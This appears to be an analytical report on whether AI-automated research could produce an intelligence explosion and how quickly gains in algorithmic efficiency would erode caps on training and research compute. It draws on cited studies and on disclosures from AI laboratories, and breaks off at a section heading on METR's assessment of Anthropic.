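Three years of progress means roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. The simulation holds compute constant from the moment the AI systems start work, so these odds are in effect the odds under a perfectly enforced freeze on chips. If they are roughly right, a freeze that began only after full automation would more likely than not fail to prevent a year of very fast progress. An earlier freeze might do better by delaying full automation.

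The 60% chance of acceleration depends heavily on judgement. It follows from placing r between 0.4 and 3.6 and spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. A slightly lower range would have made it 50%. Davidson and Houlden say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

They also assume that σ equals 1, with an exponent of 0.5 on labour. In their model, r is proportional to that exponent. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which would put the median r anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7, a range that includes both a fizzle and a strong acceleration.

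If p is negative, labour also matters less as it becomes more plentiful. At p = −0.2, still within Davidson's preferred range, a hundredfold increase in labour reduces its weight from 0.5 to about 0.28. The same rule then lowers r from 1.2 to about 0.7, well before research nears its ceiling. Progress would jump to about six times today's speed and then slow, unless the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as labour grew.

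Whitfill and Wu state that, with σ below 1 and compute fixed, progress explodes only if each discovery makes the next one easier, and by enough that human researchers alone could set off an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves open whether labour can replace compute. It accepts that experimental compute may be a strong complement to labour, but models only how AI labour replaces human labour.

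Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ by estimating how much each gain in AI capability currently helps research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so 15% more efficiency has taken about 15% more effort. For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, a one-point gain must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and is rising.

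By this estimate, the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026. But the threshold is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when everything after pretraining is included. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would be about 7%, and the loop would already have crossed it.

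## Whether new algorithms can be found and used with little compute

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ so much because one assumes that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. One way to check this assumption is to look at the papers that introduced today's algorithms, which usually describe the experiments behind them.

### What 36 innovations took to develop

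Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Both were leading open models when they came out, and Meta and DeepSeek described their methods in detail. For each innovation, Barnett, who works at MIRI, added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

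The last column of this table converts some of his figures into running time on eight H100s at 40% of peak speed.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Processes all of a text's tokens in parallel | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| Rotary position embedding (2021) | Encodes where each token stands in the text | 9.6 × 10^19 | 8 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Moves less data around the chip | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2 days |
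| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Divide compute between model size and training data | 1.05 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4 years |

Nine of the 36 algorithms took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so their inventors only had to check that they ran faster. Some still needed many chips at once. For example, a 2021 method for splitting a model across a cluster used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

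Barnett then counted how many of the innovations various caps would have allowed. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

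However, the half of the innovations that fit under the GPT-2 cap are mostly the older ones, and none of the catalogue's eight from 2024 would have fitted. Excluding the nine that took almost no FLOP, the compute used for a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware about 2.1-fold. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. If compute and hardware keep growing at these rates, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap near those levels might slow progress.

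The result for eight H100s is also less certain than the one for GPT-2. Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 of the innovations, and ten of those took more than 10^22 FLOP. Because the missing cases mostly used a lot of compute, the result probably understates how effective a hardware cap would have been.

A cap could also be a budget that renews, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, one of Barnett's examples. The transformer's experiments would have used 4% of one month's budget, while those for multi-token prediction would have used 32 years' worth. But the multi-token prediction researchers had plenty of compute. Under a tight budget, they would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner, as Barnett points out.

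### What the catalogue can miss

The catalogue covers only published successes, so it omits failed experiments and any discoveries that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret. If a laboratory tries 20 ideas, each using similar compute, for every one that works, an innovation like the transformer takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which is still less than GPT-2 took. Multi-token prediction would take nearly 8 × 10^24. Failed experiments therefore matter a great deal only for discoveries that need a lot of compute.

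Researchers also use large runs to learn which small-scale results hold at larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Data filtering may be one of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper in which removing poor training data helped small runs, but the benefit shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter. A laboratory that could run only small experiments would adopt some changes like this by mistake. Barnett counts the compute used in the paper that introduced an innovation, which often leaves out the later work showing that it still helped in larger models.

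The catalogue's most serious gap is that it gives every innovation equal weight. A cap that allows half of them might allow nearly all of the progress or very little of it, depending on whether the large gains are among them. The cap's effect also depends on how large a training run has to be before those gains appear.

### Gains that grow with scale

Before the transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the two designs by training small versions of each, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

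The advantage grows because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. The fitted curves are

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

where C is training compute in FLOP and 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could avoid. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.28, with C here the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles it. By the scale of typical models in 2017, the extrapolated advantage is about 77-fold.

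The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, but researchers didn't need a large cluster to discover it. Its advantage was already about eightfold at 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 can do in less than half a minute.

Other innovations would be easier to miss with little compute. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided algorithmic advances into *compute-independent* ones, which help at every scale, and *compute-dependent* ones, which give most of their benefit in large models. They tested several advances on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the table, a value of 2 would mean that the change let a model reach the baseline's loss with half the compute, and a value below 1 means that the change made training less efficient.

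| Change | Type | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which steadies the numbers inside the network | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

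A laboratory that screened ideas on the smaller model would have rejected the last two changes, although developers now use them in large models. Even in the larger model, though, neither reached 1, so they had become less harmful but did not yet help. The changes labeled independent also depended on scale, since roughly doubling the model's size cut their combined gain by about half. If that pattern continued, some of the improvements that take the least compute to find would help little in a frontier model.

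Josephson (2025), a member of the team, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain from algorithms. He argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which would make a software intelligence explosion harder.

Barnett's figures contradict half of this argument, because the transformer is the largest advance on Josephson's list and its inventors developed it with very little compute. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often find compute-dependent innovations in smaller experiments first. The claim about validation is better supported, since only larger runs could show how far the transformer's advantage would grow.

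Josephson also accepts that laboratories don't need constant frontier-scale runs. He thinks experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably enough for good researchers to pick out promising compute-dependent ideas. Laboratories call these experiments small, but few outside researchers could afford them. If he is right, a cap of eight chips would block many of them, while a limit on the size of frontier training runs would block hardly any.

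### How much past progress depended on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also estimates how much individual innovations contributed. It measures the smaller ones by ablation, putting an older component back into a modern transformer to see how much more compute the model needs. Switching to a newer activation function (the simple formula applied inside each layer) cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and rotary position embedding cut it by a factor of 1.44. Changing the learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

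Such gains also overlap. Multiplying the separately measured gains from four changes predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but making all four changes together gave only a 1.33-fold gain. Multiplying published gains will therefore probably overestimate total progress.

Extrapolating the fitted curves to the scale of typical notable models in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Because gains multiply, it helps to count them in doublings:

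| Source of gain | Size at 2023 scale | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Everything else counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |

The first two innovations depend on scale and together account for 88% of the doublings. For models trained with 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have yielded a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law implies for better chips over the same period.

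In Barnett's catalogue, the experiments behind the transformer took about a fiftieth of GPT-2's compute, and those behind Chinchilla took about fifty times GPT-2's. Chinchilla corrected a 2020 scaling rule that put too much compute into larger models and too little into training data. Later work attributed the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 study. The two rules perform about equally well at the scales that study tested, and Chinchilla's does better only in larger runs. A strict GPT-2 cap would have let researchers find the transformer, but it might have kept them from finding the better scaling law and would have made that law much less useful.

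The 3,360-fold total is uncertain because the LSTM experiments stop at about 10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10^22, about five orders of magnitude higher. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would fall to 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, the total would rise to nearly 36,000-fold, even with the curves still matching the measurements at 10^16. Scale-dependent innovations supply most of the gain in all three cases, so that finding is better supported than the total.

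The larger doubt is that the experiments leave out improvements in training data. Epoch AI argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, and notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is similar evidence. Developers may still need a lot of compute to produce good data, but a limit on the size of training runs would not stop them from producing it.

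On the other hand, the paper may understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale, because it treats the gain from mixture of experts as a constant twofold. In this design, a model contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few for each token. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

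Nobody has made a comparable measurement for reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale as well, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before it can learn from its successes. Small models also seem to stop improving at a lower level than large ones. Barnett's catalogue also leaves out reinforcement learning, so the evidence on both sides is weakest for the methods that have recently mattered most.

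### How much this weakens the case for an explosion

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend on how fast algorithms have improved for a given amount of research. If part of the measured improvement came from larger training runs, researchers with a fixed stock of chips should expect less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the effect is probably small. It depends on how companies measure their progress, which he illustrates with invented numbers:

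1. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. From its old scaling curve, the company works out that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives a gain of about 3.
3. A laboratory with fixed compute couldn't have made the larger run. To find out what it would have gained, the company has to train the 2026 algorithms with the old 10^25 FLOP.
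4. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

The correction is small because compute only tripled between the two models, which was too little to make the new algorithms much more valuable. The error can be much larger over a wider range of compute. In Davidson's other invented example, mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP. Someone who measured the gain only at 10^25 FLOP would badly overestimate it for a laboratory limited to 10^20.

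*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports the choice of a recent baseline. It considers a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts. Their efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, even though the paper assumes it is always twice that of ordinary transformers. Comparing each model with the previous year's algorithms, as Davidson supposes companies do, avoids most of this illusory growth.

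Even a modest correction could matter, though. Going from 10/3 to 2.5 removes about a quarter of the growth in efficiency, measured in doublings. That would lower an uncorrected estimate of 1.2 for the returns parameter r to about 0.9, below the level at which progress keeps accelerating. (Davidson and Houlden's own 1.2 already allows for constant compute, so the correction doesn't apply directly to it.)

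Only AI companies can make real measurements, which would be far more useful than invented figures. Davidson asks them to publish how well a model performs when trained with their new algorithms and the previous generation's compute, compared with the scaling curve for the old algorithms. In his example, this takes one extra training run, a third the size of the new model's run. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he and James Tillman also discuss the case for making such data public.

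### What follows for each limit

A cap on the size of training runs may do little to stop people from finding new algorithms, but it may still make those algorithms less useful. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company limited to 10^20 FLOP could find mixture of experts and get a 10% gain from it, while a company free to use 10^25 FLOP would get a fourfold gain. Every innovation in Barnett's catalogue would have fitted within the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, since even the one that used the most compute took less than half that amount in total. But some would have been much less useful to anyone who obeyed the treaty.

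Forethought argues that this weakens the case for the treaty's ban on research. Scher and colleagues wanted the ban because they expected the compute needed for a given capability to keep falling by two thirds a year. If much of that fall came from growing training runs, a cap would slow it, and the cap would stay effective for longer even without a ban. However, researchers could collect algorithms that work better at larger scale while the cap was in force. A country that then left the treaty would gain from both a larger training run and the improved performance of its stored algorithms at that size.

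A cap on research compute looks less effective at preventing the discovery of new algorithms. The experiments behind all 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The hypothetical laboratory with 100,000 H100s could do that much computing in about ten hours, or in about two days with a fifth of its chips. Counting failed experiments would multiply the total, and newer innovations take more compute, but a laboratory of this size could still run many small tests. The cap would mainly limit larger tests, which show whether an idea keeps working at scale.

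Scale dependence is a problem for Plan A, which would increase the largest training runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while governments held back algorithmic progress. Forethought argues that larger runs would make the forbidden improvements easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer, for example, even a badly built one might now need only a hundredth of the compute that an LSTM does, so researchers wouldn't need much skill to see the advantage.

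A limit on AI's research ability has a similar weakness if companies remain free to buy chips, because more chips would make it easier for human researchers to spot the innovations that work at each new training scale. If the total stock of chips were fixed as well, the main danger would be an AI researcher that could tell from small tests which ideas would work in the largest run available. A limit on research ability would address that danger directly. Epoch AI suggests that capable AI researchers could also get around fixed training compute by finding a great many improvements that work at any scale, or a few that give large gains at the current one. It thinks both are probably hard, since people would otherwise have found such improvements already.

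While compute was growing quickly, people had little reason to look for algorithmic improvements that need little of it. Barnett thinks a strict cap could turn research towards methods that take less compute to develop and are more useful in small models. Those methods would also help a covert project most, because it could use them on clusters small enough to escape inspection.

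## How fast efficiency gains wear down a fixed compute cap

If a cap is fixed at 10^26 FLOP, better methods will let a developer that obeys it train a better model every year. They will also reduce the number of chips that a developer evading the cap needs to match a model that once took a large, conspicuous cluster. How quickly both happen depends on the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The common estimate of threefold a year is based on pretraining, and newer work that measures capability more broadly gives a higher estimate.

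### The sixfold estimate

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Its researchers combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into one capability scale, then fitted a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here C is a model's training compute, k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures how good the methods are. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

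To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in method. Only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

Three model families are thin evidence for such an important number. The original Llama models imply a fivefold yearly gain, Llama 2 implies fourfold and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no gain) to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, and got a gain of about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

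Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found efficiency gains of two- to sixfold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment leaves out secret methods and everything after pretraining, so it probably understates the gain at leading laboratories. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps large models less.

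Their result matters for a cap because a laboratory can improve its data without a large training run. Patel and Han relay Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such improvements simply by training models on different datasets and seeing which performs better. If so, AI could speed up data improvement, one of the main things that weaken a cap.

### What the cap is worth after one year and after two

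Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP and efficiency grows sixfold a year. After one year, a developer at the cap can train a model that would have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP when the cap began. After two years, it can train one that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27. In general, if efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer at the cap can train a model that would originally have taken 10^26 × g^t FLOP.

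The same sixfold yearly gain in efficiency also helps anyone hiding training runs from inspectors. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train at the start takes only 10^24 after about 2.6 years (ln(100)/ln(6)).

If AI doubles the pace of research, the yearly gain is squared, so sixfold becomes 36-fold.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Worth of the cap after one year | After two years | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
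|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold (3-fold at twice the pace) | 9 × 10^26 | 8.1 × 10^27 | 2.1 years |
| 36-fold (6-fold at twice the pace) | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.3 years |

At the low end of the range of efficiency gains in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the cap would stay effective indefinitely, but at the high end, 10^24 FLOP would be enough after 14 months.

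These figures assume that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, but some of them probably depend on larger training runs. If a quarter of the doublings did, a developer stuck at the cap would gain about 3.8-fold a year instead of sixfold, and the 2.6 years would become 3.4. The figures also assume that the cap doesn't slow the search for better methods, which is about right for a limit on single training runs but not for a limit on all of a laboratory's chips.

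A fixed cap would still remove a lot of growth. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a sixfold efficiency gain, that makes effective compute grow about 30-fold a year, or 4.9 doublings. A cap would leave only the 2.6 doublings from efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies a similar split. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year on its scale, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3.

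If AI doubled the pace of research, that would be enough to cancel the cap's effect on the rate of progress. Effective compute would grow 36-fold a year under the cap, compared with 30-fold with neither the cap nor the speed-up.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its training runs

Kaplan disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but that compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

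The last two statements are compatible if we distinguish compute for training runs from compute for research. The hypothetical laboratory with 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use only 8% of its capacity. It could keep every model it released below the cap and still be very short of compute for experiments. Kaplan's disclosure therefore weakens the case for caps on single training runs but gives some support to caps on research compute.

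The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He therefore wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

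The disclosure shows that FLOP thresholds, such as the legal ones at 10^26, are most lenient towards the developers that use compute most efficiently, since they can build a given model with less of it. McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It expects this change to cover more of its own models than of most other developers', because it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

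Lowering the threshold tenfold would help only briefly. Better methods would make up for the cut in about 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, and in less than eight months if it improves 36-fold a year.

Plans that rely on watching large clusters, such as Plan A, have a related problem. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user 2001zhaozhao concludes that covert projects are easier than Plan A's planners assumed, so the pause cannot last as long. To see how fast the problem grows, take a group that wants to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in six months with H100s at 40% of peak speed. It needs about 16,000 of them. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and the group gets the new methods, it can train an equally capable model with:

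- about 2,600 H100s after one year
- about 440 after two years
- about 73 after three years

Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, the initial cluster would cost about $500 million. Three years later, the hardware for the same capability would cost about $1 million.

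Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the models it released. Vladimir Nesov, in the same discussion, thinks Mythos and Fable, and perhaps Opus 5.5, probably used more than 10^26. The models under 10^26 would then be Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. The statement also doesn't cover models Anthropic hasn't released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that Kaplan's charts include three of these, and that the one from November scores well above Fable 5.2.

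This correction is fair, but it changes the dates more than the conclusion. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov guesses, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, training an equivalent model would need less than 10^26 FLOP after about seven months. Training compute is also hard to estimate from outside. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used about 50,000 H100s, and he halved that guess after the disclosure.

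### What OpenAI's loss data can and cannot show

OpenAI's pretraining losses might seem a more direct measure of how fast methods are improving. The company tested 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8.

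Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham, in an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Reducing loss from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

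It would be a mistake to use that factor of seven in the erosion calculation, because converting loss into effective compute requires a scaling curve, including the lowest loss any model could reach on the test. Suppose OpenAI's curve has the exponent of 0.093 that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fitted to small transformers. If the lowest possible loss were zero, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 7 times the effective compute. If it were 0.5, the same fall would take about 130 times the effective compute.

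Even an exact figure for effective compute wouldn't show how much of the growth came from better algorithms. A 30-fold rise could come from ten times the training compute and methods three times as efficient, or from three times the compute and methods ten times as efficient. Loss depends only on the product of compute and efficiency, and laboratories usually keep their training compute secret. A compute cap would have prevented most of the rise in the first case but much less in the second.

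The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the bend in METR's chart without any acceleration from AI, and criticises METR for leaving this explanation out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem with a model known as Spud, released around March 2026, close to the bend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply two years of ordinary human research and do several larger training runs on compute it already had. The timing fits, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months each, and five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2.

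gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that it is the explanation others have to beat. If it is right, the recent rate includes a one-time catch-up and shouldn't continue for long. (OpenAI itself is less reassuring, and says a similar burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.) A cap on training compute would have stopped the larger runs, but the company would still have had two years of unused research.

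The measurements are also in doubt. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which tends to make tokens longer and each one harder to predict. That could hide some early progress and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend, and sevenfold is a large change for such problems to produce.

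To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, OpenAI would have to publish the training compute behind each point, or use its new methods to train a model with the same compute as an old one. Davidson has asked companies to run the second test.

### Why falling prices are a different measure

Epoch AI's estimate of how fast AI prices are falling is even higher. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question,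 a 750-fold drop.

This figure measures the price of running a model, while algorithmic efficiency concerns the compute needed to train one. The price of an answer depends on how many tokens the model writes, how much compute each token takes, what that compute costs and the seller's profit margin. Cheaper hardware accounts for about a 1.3-fold drop in price a year, which leaves a tenfold drop for everything else. Some of that may come from lower margins.

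A developer can also use more training compute to make a model cheaper to run, by training a smaller model on far more text than would be best if only training compute mattered. Patel and Han write that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained in this sense. This method lowers the price of a given score, but a training cap would restrict it. The 13-fold figure could therefore overstate or understate gains in algorithmic efficiency, and could mislead a regulator who used it to plan a training cap.

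The price trend matters more for a cap on the total stock of chips, because AI research agents also need chips to run. If half of the 13-fold yearly fall in price, on a log scale, came from models needing less computing per answer, a fixed set of chips could run about 3.6 times as many equally able agents each year as the year before.

### Reinforcement learning and longer inference

A model's capability depends on more than pretraining, so a cap on pretraining compute would wear down faster than gains in pretraining efficiency alone suggest. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but their score on Epoch AI's capability index rose from about 126 to 152. The best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, while loss was flat, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which write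 out intermediate steps before they answer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that these changes came within the same few months, so it is hard to say which mattered most. It also found one exception to the acceleration, WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such constrained settings.

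Counting all training compute, as California's law does, brings reinforcement learning under the limit but leaves out inference. A company that has its model write a hundred solutions to a problem and keeps the best one uses about a hundred times as much inference compute as it would for one solution, and no additional training compute.

This affects the sixfold estimate too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares capability with training compute only, but several of the best models it covers reached their scores by reasoning at length, so some of the apparent gain in training efficiency comes from extra inference compute. A cap on training compute would not limit that part, but a cap on the stock of chips would make companies choose between longer reasoning and their other work.

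### Lowering the cap, starting low or capping chips

Supporters of compute caps know that algorithms improve. The obvious remedy is to lower the cap to match, and Aguirre's proposed international agency would have the power to do so. To hold effective compute steady against a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, a regulator would have to cut a cap of 10^26 FLOP by about 14% every month. The cap would fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three.

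However, the regulator would have to know how fast efficiency was improving. If it lowered the cap to offset threefold annual gains when the true rate was sixfold, the cap would allow eight times the intended effective compute after three years. If it assumed sixfold gains when the true rate was threefold, the cap would allow only an eighth of the intended amount.

A regulator could also adjust the schedule when progress sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a way to detect such accelerations on simulated data, and it usually caught a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two to three months. That delay is tolerable, because if efficiency had moved from a sixfold to a 36-fold yearly rate, the cap would be only about 1.6 times too loose after three months. But the method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so a government would need other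 evidence before tightening a cap. It also could not undo the training of models that companies already had.

Another reply is to set the cap far below the frontier, as MIRI's draft treaty does at 10^24 FLOP. This needs no monthly schedule or precise estimate. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, each factor of ten between the cap and the dangerous level lasts about 15 months, so a hundredfold margin lasts about 2.6 years, or 1.3 if AI doubles the pace of research. But developers immediately lose the right to train, even for harmless purposes, new models as large as many already in use, and the regulator still has to lower the cap when the margin runs out.

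A cap on the total stock of chips is better suited to the problem because it also slows the research that wears the cap down. If Greenblatt's exponents hold and the researchers stay the same, halving research compute would slow algorithmic progress by 27%. The yearly efficiency gain would fall from sixfold to about 3.7-fold, and it would take 3.5 years instead of 2.6 for 10^24 FLOP to do the work of 10^26. That delay is useful, but more capable AI researchers could shorten it.

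The unit of compute is also less stable than it looks. Nesov notes that Nvidia's new Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while older chips usually did twice as many. A laboratory that learned to train well with 8-bit numbers would get much more computing from the same chips. A stock cap would have to specify which kind of operation it counted, and that definition might have to change as methods improved.

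Small clusters are a problem for every version of a chip cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* states that the amount of monitored compute "needs to expand (or begin large)" for inspectors to keep detecting training to a given level. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, then after about 3.9 years the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could match today's 10^26 FLOP training run within six months. A server with eight H100s could do so after about 4.2 years, and a single H100 after 5.4. If AI doubled the pace of research, these improvements would take half as long.

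Scale-dependent methods and the memory that large models need would probably push those dates back. But well before a single chip was enough, inspectors would have to watch servers in universities, hospitals and small companies, as well as the few large data centres that had made compute easy to count.

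## Whether AI or compute drove the recent speed-up at Anthropic

The more a laboratory's progress depends on compute, the more a cap on research compute would slow it. The most direct evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR attributes most of the company's recent speed-up to AI. Three weeks after METR published it, Tadepalli argued that much of the speed-up METR attributed to AI came from research compute instead.

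### What METR measured

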